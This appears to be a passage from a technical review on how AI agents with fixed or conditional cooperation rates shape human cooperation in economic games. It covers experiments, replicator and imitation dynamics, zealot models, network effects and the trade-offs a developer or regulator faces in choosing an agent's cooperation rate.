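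The paper also tests the two rules on data from the sixty-round experiment with responsive programs. People earned the most by always cooperating, whether the program was "extortionate" or "generous". As they became more cooperative, their gain relative to the program's was the same in both cases, but the extortionate program ended up further ahead of them. Selfish learners should have learned to cooperate with both. In the first three rounds, people cooperated 31% of the time with each program. By the last three, they cooperated 85% of the time with the generous one and only 33% with the extortionate one.

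That result fits a concern for fairness, but it comes from only 28 people. With milder versions of the programs, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant (65% against 40% over the whole game). *Dynamics of Human Cooperation in Economic Games* (2015) offers a rival explanation, in which people learn by simple reinforcement and small differences in how often they cooperate at first can grow into opposite habits. Its model predicted people's choices better when it included an extra value for mutual cooperation, so the reinforcement explanation doesn't rule out social motives.

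The difference disappeared when people knew in advance that they were playing a computer, which matters more for an AI partner. If fairness did cause the difference, people who think the agent is human might end up cooperating at about its rate, while those who know it is a machine would learn selfishly and defect.

### The long-run rates compared

These are the long-run human cooperation rates in the 5/3/1/0 game:

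| How the person learns or reacts | q = 0 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.8 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payoffs, trying both moves enough | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tit-for-tat | 0% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 25% | 63% | 85% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 50% | 50% | 50% | first move forever |
| Noisy best reply, λ = 1 | 27% | 18% | 14% | 12% |
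| Slow reinforcement, aspiration 2 | 41% | 27% | 11% | near 0% |
| Fairness-minded learning | just above 0% | just above 50% | just above 80% | 100% |

A group that mixes these types could have almost any average, but experiments between people give some idea of which types are common. *Direct reciprocity among humans* (Rossetti and Hilbe, 2023) reviewed games without a known last round and found that people mostly use tit-for-tat and its variants, grim trigger or constant defection. It found little support for win-stay-lose-shift, although that strategy does well in evolutionary simulations. In *Inferring Strategies from Observations in Long Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Experiments* (Montero-Porras, Grujić and colleagues, 2022), 188 people played 100 rounds, some with the same partner throughout and some with a new one each round. Some of those with a fixed partner did play something like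 win-stay-lose-shift, while others played something like tit-for-tat, constant cooperation or constant defection.

They also concluded that experiments shorter than 25 rounds mostly capture the learning phase. If the same applies to an AI partner, people might spend the first half of our fifty-round game learning. But people may not use the same strategy with a partner that never reacts as they do with each other, since tit-for-tat is partly a way to influence what the partner does.

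### Beliefs that nobody tests

People can abandon tit-for-tat for this reason only if they find out that the agent doesn't react to what they do. Someone who always cooperates with an agent that always cooperates never finds this out because, as Rossetti and Hilbe point out, a conditional cooperator would have behaved the same way. A person who believes that defecting would bring retaliation sees no evidence against that belief and keeps cooperating. Game theorists call this a self-confirming equilibrium. It can hold even for people who would exploit the agent if they knew it wouldn't retaliate.

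Whether a person should test the belief depends on the retaliation they fear. Suppose fifty rounds remain and the person cares only about points. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the person loses 1 point overall by defecting once as a test. If the partner always cooperates, the person gains 98 points by finding this out. The person should therefore try a defection unless they are about 99% sure the partner plays tit-for-tat. Grim trigger deters defection much more, because the person would lose 96 points over the rest of the game by defecting once, against a possible gain of 100. A person who thinks grim trigger is slightly more likely than not should keep cooperating.

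The 80% agent's fixed rate is easier to detect because the agent sometimes defects after the person cooperates, which rules out strict tit-for-tat. The person may still suspect that it cooperates less after they defect, say 20% of the time instead of 80%. That is the smallest drop that would make steady cooperation worthwhile, since defecting would gain 1.8 points immediately and lose 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points in the next round.

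To find out, the person can defect a few times and see what the agent does in the round after each defection. If they start out undecided and go by what it does most often, their chance of correctly concluding that the agent is unresponsive is:

| Test defections | Chance of the right conclusion |
|---|---|
| 1 | 80% |
| 3 | 90% |
| 5 | 94% |
| 9 | 98% |

About five test defections are therefore enough for most purposes. A person would need about 25 to distinguish the fixed agent, with about 95% reliability, from one that reacts more weakly and still cooperates 50% of the time after a defection. But the person does not need to make that distinction, because constant defection earns more than constant cooperation against either agent.

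Players lose nothing by testing whether the agent retaliates if it really is unresponsive, and many would test it without meaning to. A tit-for-tat player copies the 80% agent's defections, and so defects in about ten of fifty rounds. That gives the player about ten chances to notice that the agent doesn't retaliate. With an agent that always cooperates, the same player never defects and gets no such chances. People might therefore cooperate more with a 100% agent than with an 80% agent for reasons unrelated to gratitude or fairness.

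Even then, slips would provide some evidence. A person who makes the wrong move by accident in 2% of rounds would average one slip in fifty rounds, though 36% of such people would make none. Slips also matter for people who learn by reinforcement. Izquierdo and colleagues found that small error rates could undo the cooperation their simulated pairs had locked into. When aspirations were low enough for mutual defection to satisfy both players, one mistaken defection could move a pair away from cooperation, but one mistaken cooperation did not stop a pair from defecting.

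To check how much cooperation depends on an untested belief that the agent will retaliate, an experimenter can tell every participant that the agent is a machine but tell only some that its cooperation rate is fixed. Those who know the rate is fixed should cooperate less out of fear of retaliation, while cooperation out of fairness should change less.

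## Theory: populations where people meet both AI agents and each other

AI agents' cooperation rate can affect how people treat each other, because most people who deal with AI agents also deal with other people. A driver may meet an automated car at one junction and a human driver at the next, without knowing which is which. If drivers learn from automated cars to give way less often, they will also give way less often to other drivers, who may change their own behavior in turn.

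### When people learn only from each other

Guo and colleagues model a large population with y agents per human. Any two individuals are equally likely to meet, and a person makes the same move whether the partner is a human or an agent. If a share x of people cooperate and each agent cooperates with probability q, the chance that a random partner cooperates is:

m = (x + yq) / (1 + y)

Suppose half of the people cooperate and there is one agent that cooperates 80% of the time for every two people, so y is 0.5. Then m is 0.9/1.5, or 60%. The formula for the gain from cooperating is the same as with a single partner, except that m replaces q.

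People change their moves according to replicator dynamics, a standard rule under which the move that earns more spreads through the population:

rate of change of x = x(1 − x) × gain / (1 + y)

People learn from others who made a different move, so the factor x(1 − x) is largest when people are evenly split between the two moves and zero when everyone makes the same one. Dividing by 1 + y slows the change because some of the individuals people meet are agents, and under this rule nobody copies an agent.

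The population also stops changing if both moves earn the same, which happens when m equals the break-even rate, b. Setting (x + yq)/(1 + y) equal to b and solving for x gives:

x* = b + y(b − q)

The prisoner's dilemma has no break-even rate, so x falls to zero whatever the values of q and y, and the agents change only the speed of the decline. With the 5/3/1/0 payoffs and one agent per person, when half of the people cooperate, cooperation declines at 58% of its usual speed if the agents always cooperate and at 42% if they always defect. The decline is faster with cooperative agents because they make defection more profitable.

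In the stag hunt, x* is a tipping point. If x is slightly above it, cooperation earns more than defection, so x rises and the advantage grows. With the payoffs used earlier (R = 1, T = 0.6, P = 0 and S = −0.2), b is 1/3. Without agents, the population reaches full cooperation if more than a third of people cooperate at the start, and full defection if fewer do. Always-cooperating agents lower the tipping point to 1/3 − 2y/3, which reaches zero at y = 0.5, or one agent for every two people. At or above that ratio, full cooperation is the only stable outcome, although a few people must cooperate at the start so that others can learn from them.

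In the snowdrift game, x* is a stable mix. If the share of people who cooperate, x, rises above x*, defection earns more and x falls back. With T = 1.2, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0, b is 5/7, so about 71% of people cooperate when there are no agents. Agents that always defect raise this share to 5/7 + 5y/7, which reaches 100% at y = 0.4. Agents that always cooperate lower it to 5/7 − 2y/7, which reaches zero at y = 2.5.

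| Agents' cooperation rate | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | full defection from y = 2 | full cooperation from y = 0.4 |
| 50% | full cooperation from y = 2 | full cooperation from y = 1.33 |
| 80% | full cooperation from y = 0.71 | full defection from y = 8.3 |
| 100% | full cooperation from y = 0.5 | full defection from y = 2.5 |

These thresholds depend on the payoffs. In the other stag hunt, with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, b is 2/3. Guaranteeing full cooperation there takes two always-cooperating agents per person, or five agents per person that cooperate 80% of the time.

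In the snowdrift game, adding agents that never cooperate makes people cooperate more but doesn't raise their average payoff. As long as a mix of cooperating and defecting people is stable, people adjust to the agents until a random partner, human or agent, cooperates 5/7 of the time. Their average payoff is the same 0.86 without agents, with 0.4 always-defecting agents per person (when every human cooperates), and with 2.5 always-cooperating agents per person (when no human does).

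The results also depend on people making the same move towards everyone. If people can recognize agents, they can play one game with agents and a separate one with each other. In the stag hunt, they could cooperate with reliable agents and still chase hares when they meet each other. The agents' cooperation rate would then affect how people treat each other only if habits carried over from one kind of partner to the other.

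The models also simplify by assuming that AI agents act independently. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, describe this assumption as typical of such models, although in practice one company may own many agents and coordinate what they do.

### When people also copy agents

Guo and colleagues also use a second rule, pairwise comparison, under which people can copy agents as well as each other. A person picks another individual at random. If that individual made the other move, the person copies it with probability:

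1 / (1 + e^(−K × (other move's payoff − own move's payoff)))

K is the imitation strength. At K = 0, the person copies half the time, whatever the payoffs. At a very high K, they copy the other move almost every time it earns more and almost never when it earns less.

The case of K = 0 has a simple solution. Defectors meet cooperators and copy half of them, so they become cooperators at the rate ½(1 − x)(x + yq)/(1 + y). Cooperators become defectors at the rate ½x(1 − x + y(1 − q))/(1 + y). Subtracting the second from the first gives:

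rate of change of x = y(q − x) / (2(1 + y))

So x moves towards q and stops there, in every game and with any number of agents. Cooperators copy defectors as often as defectors copy cooperators, so copying between people cancels out and only copying from agents has a lasting effect on x.

This takes longer when there are fewer agents per person. If each person makes one comparison a day, the gap between x and q halves in about 15 days with one agent for every ten people, and in about 140 days with one for every hundred.

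At higher values of K, the payoffs matter too. The table gives the long-run human cooperation rate with one agent per person. The stag hunt and snowdrift payoffs are the same as before, and the prisoner's dilemma is one that Guo and colleagues use, with T = 1.3, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2.

| Imitation strength | Prisoner's dilemma, q = 0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma, q = 0.9 | Stag hunt, q = 0.1 | Stag hunt, q = 0.9 | Snowdrift, q = 0.1 | Snowdrift, q = 0.9 |
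|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K = 0 | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| K = 1 | 7% | 82% | 8% | 94% | 22% | 87% |
| K = 10 | 1% | 7% | 1% | 100% | 83% | 69% |
| K = 100 | 0% | 0% | 0% or 100% | 100% | 100% | 55% |

At K = 1, people in all three games end up cooperating at a rate fairly close to the agents' rate. At K = 100, the results are close to those of replicator dynamics. Guo and colleagues report the same pattern from their calculations and simulations. In one sentence they swap the labels, calling agents with q = 0.1 cooperative and those with q = 0.9 defective, but they use the labels correctly in their definitions and the rest of their results.

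The effect of the agents reverses only in the snowdrift game. Cooperative agents give people more cooperation to copy, but they also make defection more profitable. When there are only a few agents, these two effects balance at:

K = 1/(T − R) + 1/(S − P)

This threshold is 7 with the payoffs given earlier. Agents that cooperate more often than the break-even rate raise human cooperation below the threshold and lower it above the threshold.

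### Zealots and the snowdrift game

Masuda (2012), in *Evolution of cooperation driven by zealots*, had already found that cooperative agents help in the snowdrift game, which seems to contradict the replicator result. Masuda's zealots are individuals who always cooperate, and could be people or machines. Each individual has a score of:

1 − w + w × payoff

where w, between 0 and 1, is the intensity of selection. From time to time, a person adopts the move of someone else in the population, zealots included, and individuals with higher scores are more likely to be the model. At w = 0, everyone is equally likely. At w = 1, the chance is proportional to the payoff.

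Masuda mainly studies a simplified prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, S = P = 0 and T above 1. Everyone ends up cooperating if:

T ≤ 1 + y/w

The condition comes from comparing the two moves when almost everyone cooperates. A cooperator then has a score of 1 and a defector 1 − w + wT, which is higher by w(T − 1). But the zealots add y extra cooperators per person for people to copy. Cooperation takes over if this advantage in numbers at least matches the defectors' advantage in score, so y must be at least w(T − 1).

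With w = 0.1 and T = 1.5, one zealot for every twenty people is enough. With w = 1, it takes one for every two people. When there are too few zealots, the population settles on a mix, for which Masuda gives a formula:

| Temptation and zealots | Human cooperation, w = 0.1 | Human cooperation, w = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1.5, one zealot per 20 people | 100% | 10% |
| T = 1.5, one zealot per 10 people | 100% | 20% |
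| T = 2.5, one zealot per 20 people | 55% | 3% |
| T = 2.5, one zealot per 10 people | 80% | 7% |

Masuda's payoffs make cooperation easier than in a full prisoner's dilemma. S and P are both zero, so a cooperator who meets a defector earns the same as a defector would, and players have no reason to defect out of fear that their partner will.

Masuda also considers imperfect zealots, and finds that they do almost as well as perfect ones if they are committed 90% of the time. This result doesn't apply to an agent fixed at q = 0.9. When an imperfect zealot isn't acting on its commitment, it copies others as an ordinary person would. Once everyone else cooperates, it has no defectors to copy, so it cooperates every time. A 90% agent keeps defecting in one encounter in ten, and people can copy its defection as well as its cooperation. When selection is very weak, imperfect zealots lead people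 to full cooperation, whereas 90% agents lead them to 90% cooperation.

In Masuda's snowdrift game, with T = 1.5, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0, half of the people cooperate when there are no zealots. Adding zealots raises this share well above half over a wide range of conditions, especially at w = 0.1. Guo and colleagues' replicator dynamics give the opposite result.

- People in Masuda's model can copy the zealots. Under replicator dynamics they can't, so cooperative agents affect them only by making defection more profitable.
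- Selection in Masuda's model is fairly weak even at w = 1. Near the even split, it has about the same effect as K = 1.3 in the pairwise rule, and w = 0.1 has the effect of K = 0.1. For these payoffs, the crossover is at K = 4, so both settings fall on the side where cooperative agents help.

Both conditions are necessary. If people don't copy agents, cooperative agents lower human cooperation in the snowdrift game no matter how weak imitation is, because K then affects only how fast behavior changes.

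In *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots*, Cardillo and Masuda (2019) later found the reversal in a single model, which used the pairwise rule and let people copy the zealots. Adding zealots to a snowdrift population lowered human cooperation at imitation strengths of 100 and 10 but raised it at a strength of 1, which is consistent with a crossover at 4.

In their stag hunt, full cooperation became the only stable outcome once the number of zealots per person passed a threshold. With a break-even rate of one half, that threshold was about 0.4 at an imitation strength of 10 and about 0.08 at a strength of 1. Weak imitation therefore makes a small group of cooperative agents more influential, even in a game where the payoffs already favor them.

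A population that will eventually cooperate fully may take far too long to get there. If agents always cooperate (making them "zealots") and people can copy them, full cooperation is the only state a finite population can never leave, so the population must eventually reach it. *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) calculates how long this takes. In Masuda's snowdrift game with one zealot per ten people, the time grows only slightly faster than the number of people if w is below 0.2. Above 0.2, it grows exponentially, so a large population would in practice stay at a mix of cooperation and defection.

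### How strongly people respond to payoffs

Whether cooperative agents help or harm thus depends partly on how closely people follow payoffs when they copy each other. *Discriminatory or Samaritan -- which AI is needed for humanity?* (2023) finds that, in the prisoner's dilemma, agents that help everyone promote more cooperation than agents that help only cooperators when people follow payoffs loosely (weak selection), but less when they follow payoffs closely (strong selection).

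In *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010), Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues measured imitation strength in the laboratory. They divided 400 students into groups of 16 and placed each group on a virtual four-by-four grid, with opposite edges joined so that everyone had four neighbors. In each of 25 rounds, each student made one move that applied to all four neighbors. The payoffs per neighbor were €0.40 for T, €0.30 for R, €0.10 for P and nothing for S. After each round, students saw what their neighbors had done and earned.

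The researchers estimated how a student's chance of switching moves depended on the difference between the student's earnings and those of the most successful neighbor who had made the other move. Their best estimate of imitation strength was 1.2 per euro, with a standard error of 0.25. Mutual cooperation with four neighbors paid €0.80 more than mutual defection, and the equivalent difference in Guo and colleagues' games is 1, so the estimate corresponds to a K of about 1. That is well below the crossover of 7 in Guo and colleagues' snowdrift game.

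A later experiment gives a similar figure. In *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) had 144 people play 50 rounds on the same kind of grid, but only some could see their neighbors' earnings. Their estimates convert to a K of about 1.0 for people who could see the earnings and 0.4 for those who couldn't. The second figure may be more relevant outside the laboratory, since a driver can see whether another car gives way but not what the other driver gains from it.

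The pairwise rule is only a rough description of people's behavior. Traulsen and colleagues found that students often switched for no visible reason, with 28% of cooperators and 25% of defectors switching even when all four neighbors had made the same move as they had. Neither Guo and colleagues' model nor Masuda's includes this unexplained switching, which considerably weakens the agents' influence. Suppose a quarter of people switch in each round regardless of what others do, and the rest follow the pairwise rule at K = 1. With one agent per person in the prisoner's dilemma, agents that cooperate 90% of the time then lead to 57% human cooperation instead of 82%, and agents that cooperate 10% of the time lead to 36% instead of 7%. Unexplained choices fell by about 4% per round during the experiment, so the agents' influence might grow over time.

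People may not be copying successful neighbors. In the first round of choices, 62% of the students' moves matched those of the most successful player in their neighborhood, themselves included. But Grujić, Röhl and colleagues reanalyzed the data in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (2012) and pointed out that this player was nearly always a defector, so anyone who defected for any reason looked like an imitator. When the researchers shuffled the neighborhoods at random, matches were only slightly less common than in the real data. The students' moves also fitted the conditional pattern that Ezaki and colleagues simulated, except that students who had just defected were less likely to cooperate when more of their neighbors had cooperated.

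The experiment by Grujić and Lenaerts gives better evidence of imitation because it varied what people could see. Those who saw their neighbors' earnings responded more strongly to large differences in earnings. But Grujić and Lenaerts note that this could be an emotional reaction to inequality rather than a decision to copy success.

These estimates favor weak imitation, but they come from people copying other people. The snowdrift prediction depends on whether people copy AI agents in the same way. Theorists often assume that they do. In *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026), for example, people choose whom to copy from the whole population, including the agents. But a person might see no reason to copy a successful machine that doesn't spend its earnings, or might not notice that it earned anything. If people copy agents less often than they copy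 each other, the agents will influence people less by example, but their effect on payoffs will stay the same.

The number of agents also matters. In Guo and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, with K = 1, no spontaneous switching and agents that cooperate 90% of the time, just under a third of people cooperate when there is one agent for every ten people, compared with 82% when there is one per person. Without agents, nobody would cooperate in the long run.

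### Where agents sit in a network

In the models so far, everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. In a network, people interact only with their neighbors, so an agent's position can matter as much as its cooperation rate.

Guo and colleagues simulated networks of 10,000 individuals, about half of them agents, with an average of four neighbors each. They set K = 10 and used a square grid, a random network and a scale-free network, in which a few individuals, called hubs, have far more neighbors than the rest. In the prisoner's dilemma, human cooperation rose with the agents' cooperation rate in all three networks. In the stag hunt, human cooperation jumped once the agents' rate was high enough.

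In the snowdrift game, adding agents lowered human cooperation on all three networks, but the effect of the agents' cooperation rate differed between them. On the grid, raising the rate lowered human cooperation further, as in a well-mixed population. On the other two networks, raising it increased human cooperation. Guo and colleagues suspected that the hubs were responsible, so they reran the scale-free network with all the agents in the least connected positions. Agents with low cooperation rates then promoted human cooperation again.

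In another test, only ten of the 10,000 individuals were agents. They made almost no difference to human cooperation when placed at random, but they had a large effect when placed in the ten best-connected positions, especially in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

Hubs have this power largely because the model adds up payoffs over all neighbors. In the prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.3 and S = −0.2, a cooperating agent with 100 neighbors, half of whom cooperate, earns 50 × 1 − 50 × 0.2 = 40 points. A defector with four neighbors can earn at most 4 × 1.3 = 5.2. Neighbors who earn so much less almost always copy the agent, although it earns more only because it plays more games. When Cardillo and Masuda used average payoffs instead of totals, their results changed for scale-free networks but stayed much the same for networks where people have more similar numbers of neighbors.

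Cooperative agents can also reduce human cooperation in a network. On a grid, cooperators can sometimes survive in the prisoner's dilemma by forming clusters in which they mostly meet each other. In *Cooperative bots exhibit nuanced effects on cooperation across strategic frameworks*, Si, He and colleagues (2024) found that human cooperation fell at K = 10 when they added bots to such a grid, 90% of which always cooperated and 10% of which always defected. This is probably because a defector next to a cooperative bot earns well, so nearby people copy the defector and the cluster breaks up. Adding bots raised human cooperation in another version, where each bot had a 90% chance of cooperating in every game and people could copy a cooperation rate instead of a single move.

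Experiments with people cast doubt on the network results. Traulsen and colleagues gave some groups the same neighbors throughout and others new ones every round. Cooperation started at about 70% in both and declined similarly, with no sign of lasting clusters. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues then simulated larger grids using rules fitted to the students' choices, and the grid still made no difference. In *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity*, Gracia-Lázaro (2012) reached the same conclusion for very different kinds of network, using the mix of defectors, cooperators and conditional cooperators found in experiments.

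In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 play a ten-round game in which each player could contribute to a pot shared with five neighbors. In some groups, they added artificial players that always contributed everything or always contributed nothing. People contributed more when they had generous neighbors and less when they had stingy ones, and the two effects were about equally strong. But the effect of the generous players did not spread beyond their direct neighbors.

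If this holds more generally, an agent on a hub can still influence many people, but only those it deals with directly. The ten best-connected positions in Guo and colleagues' scale-free network would together have roughly 1,000 neighbors, about a tenth of the population.

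## Theory: what rate a developer, regulator or user would choose

Suppose a developer fixes an agent's cooperation rate, q, and one person who knows the rate and cares only about points replies with whichever move pays better. In the snowdrift game with T = 1.2, R = 1, S = 0.5 and P = 0, the person digs if q is below 5/7 and stays in the car if it is above. The two players' joint payoff per round is then:

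- 1.7 + 0.3q while the person digs
- 1.7q once the person stays in the car

The joint payoff rises from 1.70 at q = 0 to about 1.91 just below 5/7. It drops to 1.21 just above 5/7 and climbs back to 1.70 at q = 1. The agent earns the most, 1.2, at q = 0, where it never digs and the person always does. The person would prefer q = 1, where the roles are reversed.

The stag hunt has no such conflict. With R = 1, T = 0.6, P = 0 and S = −0.2, an agent that always cooperates gets the person to cooperate too, and each earns 1, the most either can get.

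In the 5/3/1/0 prisoner's dilemma, the person defects at every rate. Raising the agent's cooperation rate q from 0 to 1 lifts the joint payoff from 2 to 5, and the person gets all 5 points. The joint payoff rises with q only when T + S is greater than 2P. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, it stays at 4 at every rate.

"More human cooperation", "more joint payoff" and "less exploitation" therefore call for different rates:

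| Goal | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Snowdrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most human cooperation | rate has no effect | above 33% | below 71% |
| Highest joint payoff | 100% | 100% | just below 71% |
| Highest payoff for the person | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Highest payoff for the agent | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fewest rounds in which the person defects on a cooperating agent | 0% | 0%, or above 33% | below 71% |

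The choice also depends on who receives the agent's points. If they go to, say, the passenger in an automated car or the company that runs the agent, a regulator has reason to count them. If they go to nobody, only the person's payoff matters, and q = 1 is best in all three games. People outside the game may matter too. When two firms "cooperate" by not undercutting each other, their customers pay more, so a regulator might want pricing agents to cooperate as little as possible.

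### A rate just below the break-even point

This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees the commitment before responding. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) shows that a leader can sometimes do better by committing to a random mix of moves than to any single move. The snowdrift game is an example for a developer who wants the highest joint payoff. The joint payoff is 1.70 if the agent always digs or never digs, but 1.91 if it digs at a rate just under 5/7. At that rate, the agent usually shares the work, but not reliably enough for the person to leave all of it to the agent.

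Committing to a mix differs from choosing at random between two firm commitments because, as Conitzer points out, the follower would see which firm commitment the leader had made. Suppose a developer sells two models of car, and 70% of the cars sold are a model that always digs, while the rest are a model that never does. If drivers can tell the models apart, they dig only when they meet the model that doesn't, and the joint payoff is 1.70 in every encounter. If they can't, they always dig, and the average joint payoff is 1.91.

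The best rate is also fragile. At exactly 5/7, a driver loses nothing by staying in the car, but doing so cuts the joint payoff from 1.91 to 1.21. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026) prove in *Pure or Unstable* that when the best commitment is a mix, it is nearly always unstable, meaning that the follower has another equally good reply that leaves the leader worse off. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability one the best commitment is unique and is either a single move or an unstable mix.

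The developer can step back from the edge. Someone who doesn't mind losing up to 0.1 points a round will reliably dig only if q is 57% or lower, where the joint payoff is 1.87. That is a cheap precaution, but noisier people require a larger one. If people follow the logit rule, with sensitivity λ to payoffs, the best rates are roughly:

| Sensitivity to payoffs | Rate with the highest joint payoff | Joint payoff |
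|---|---|---|
| Perfect | just below 71% | 1.91 |
| λ = 100 | 64% | 1.89 |
| λ = 20 | 45% | 1.81 |
| λ = 10 | 100% | 1.74 |

The best rate for the agent jumps to 100% when λ falls below about 10.5. People then make the worse move so often that holding the agent's rate down is no longer worthwhile. An agent that always digs is better, because a person who digs by mistake alongside it only adds to the total. People with λ = 10 are not especially careless, since they would still dig 99% of the time with an agent that never digs.

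People may also have to learn the rate by playing. In nearly one in five 50-round games, an agent set at a seemingly safe 65% cooperates in at least 36 rounds. Someone who saw that record would estimate the rate at 72% or more and wrongly conclude that they would do better by staying in the car.

### Sellers, users and regulators

A seller has its own reasons to prefer a particular rate. An owner who collects the agent's points wants it never to dig, because an agent that never digs earns 1.2 points from every self-interested person it meets. But when two such agents meet, both stay in their cars and earn nothing, so this policy becomes less attractive as the number of agents grows.

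Encounters between agents also change the rate a regulator would choose. In the snowdrift game, two agents that both cooperate at rate q jointly earn 3.4q − 1.4q², which is 1.71 at q = 5/7 and 2 at q = 1. If more than about 43% of an agent's encounters are with agents like itself, always digging gives the highest joint payoff overall, even though people then never dig. Agents that can recognize each other can avoid this trade-off by using one rate among themselves and another with people.

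Such recognition also carries risks. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) suggests that agents of one type might collaborate better with each other, and that a seller could indirectly create collusion by selling firms agents that keep prices high. Another type might do well by exploiting the collaborative one. The paper leaves open which types competition would favor.

Perhaps nobody chooses the rate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that models from different providers behave alike in competitive settings but differ in how much they cooperate. The models acquired these dispositions in training, and neither the developer nor the company deploying them explicitly chose them. A regulator who certifies agents by their scores on capability tests would not notice the difference in cooperation.

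In *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, Arend Hintze and Christoph Adami compare three policies for AI agents in a game played in groups of five. Each member can put $1 into a common pot, which is multiplied by a synergy factor r and split equally among all five, whether or not they contributed. With r = 3, a contributed dollar becomes $3, but only 60 cents returns to the contributor. Contributing pays for the individual only if r is at least 5, although the group gains whenever r is above 1.

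Hintze and Adami simulated 1,024 players over 10,000 generations. Each player had a probability of contributing. Players who earned more left more offspring, which inherited that probability apart from occasional mutations. Agents replaced a share of each player's four partners.

**Agents that must always contribute** did not change the threshold at which players began to contribute. It stayed at r = 5 for any share of agents, because a person gets back r/5 of each dollar they contribute, whatever the others do. The same reasoning applies to agents that contribute at any other fixed rate, since they raise the payoffs of free riders and contributors by the same amount.

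**Letting players control the agents' rate** also left the threshold at 5. Players set the agents to contribute, which did not reduce the players' own payoffs because the contributions came from the agents, and kept free riding themselves. Michigan State University's press release on the work, *Study asks*, says this policy made matters worse. In the simulations, however, players contributed under the same conditions as before, and the agents' contributions raised the total.

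**Agents that mimic the player** did lower the threshold. If a share ρ of the other k members are agents that copy the player's probability of contributing, contributing pays when:

r ≥ (k + 1) / (ρk + 1)

| Share of agents among the other four | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synergy needed, fixed or player-controlled agents | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Synergy needed, mimicking agents | 5 | 2.5 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 1 |

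The formula follows from how much a player's contribution adds to the pot. With two mimicking agents in the group, a player who contributes adds $3. At r = 3, that becomes $9, and the player gets back $1.80. If the two agents always contribute instead, the player adds only $1 and gets back 60 cents.

An agent lowers the threshold by contributing more often with contributors than with free riders. The difference between these two rates is zero for a fixed-rate agent and one for a perfect mimic. Hintze and Adami acknowledge that real agents would misread people. These errors shrink the difference. If mimics make up half of the partners and do the wrong thing 10% of the time, the required synergy rises from 1.67 to 1.92, so the policy tolerates some mistakes. A harder problem is that everyone in this game moves at once, so the agents must know a player's intentions in advance.

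The pessimistic result for player-controlled agents depends on the agents paying for their own contributions. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, participants in a related game chose an agent to play on their behalf, rather than instructing someone else to pay. Cooperation and group success rose, though less so in groups that mixed people and agents.

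### Helping everyone or only cooperators

A developer could also build agents that cooperate only with cooperators. Booker, Miranda and colleagues (2023), in *Discriminatory or Samaritan*, compare these "Discriminatory" agents with "Samaritan" agents, which always cooperate and so have a fixed rate of q = 1. In their model, people imitate others under the pairwise rule from the previous section, with imitation strength K.

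The results are simplest in the donation game, a prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. Whatever the partner does, a person earns c less by cooperating than by defecting.

Samaritans have an influence only as role models. They help cooperators and defectors equally, so they don't make cooperation pay, but defectors may copy them. With y agents per person in a large population, the equation in Booker and colleagues gives a long-run cooperation rate of:

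x = y / (e^(Kc) − 1), up to a maximum of 100%

Discriminatory agents return the move of the person they meet, so they influence people through payoffs rather than as role models. A cooperator receives b from each agent and a defector receives nothing. Cooperation spreads to everyone if agents make up more than c/b of the whole population, and dies out if they make up less.

For b = 2 and c = 1, these are the long-run human cooperation rates:

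| Agents per person | Samaritan, K = 0.1 | Samaritan, K = 1 | Samaritan, K = 5 | Discriminatory, any K above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

Which kind of agent is better therefore depends on both the number of agents and how closely people follow payoffs. Full cooperation takes fewer Samaritans than Discriminatory agents if K is below about 0.7, and more if K is above that. But with less than one agent per person, Discriminatory agents achieve nothing in this large-population model, while Samaritans achieve at least a little. The imitation strength that Traulsen and colleagues measured in students corresponds to a K of about 1, where full cooperation takes 1.7 Samaritans per person or just over one Discriminatory agent per person.

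When Booker and colleagues simulated a grid and a scale-free network, Samaritans again produced high cooperation if imitation was weak.

The journal version, *Emergence of cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's dilemma* (Zimmaro, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), adds a case in which people can tell agents from humans. It found that people cooperate more if they disregard how well the AI agents perform. Samaritans earn less than the defectors around them, so people who compare earnings have a reason not to copy them. If people copy a Samaritan half the time, whatever it earns, but still compare payoffs with each other, the 2023 equations imply that full cooperation takes 0.9 agents per person instead of 1.7 at K = 1, and about 2 instead of 147 at K = 5.

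That would be good news for fixed-rate agents, but if people don't copy machines at all, Samaritans have no effect in the donation game.

Discriminatory agents, like mimics, instead need to know what a person is about to do. With b = 2 and c = 1, a 10% error rate raises the number of agents needed per person from one to about 1.7. Reputations are one possible source of this information. Han and colleagues cite models in which agents that favor people with good reputations trigger large-scale cooperation.

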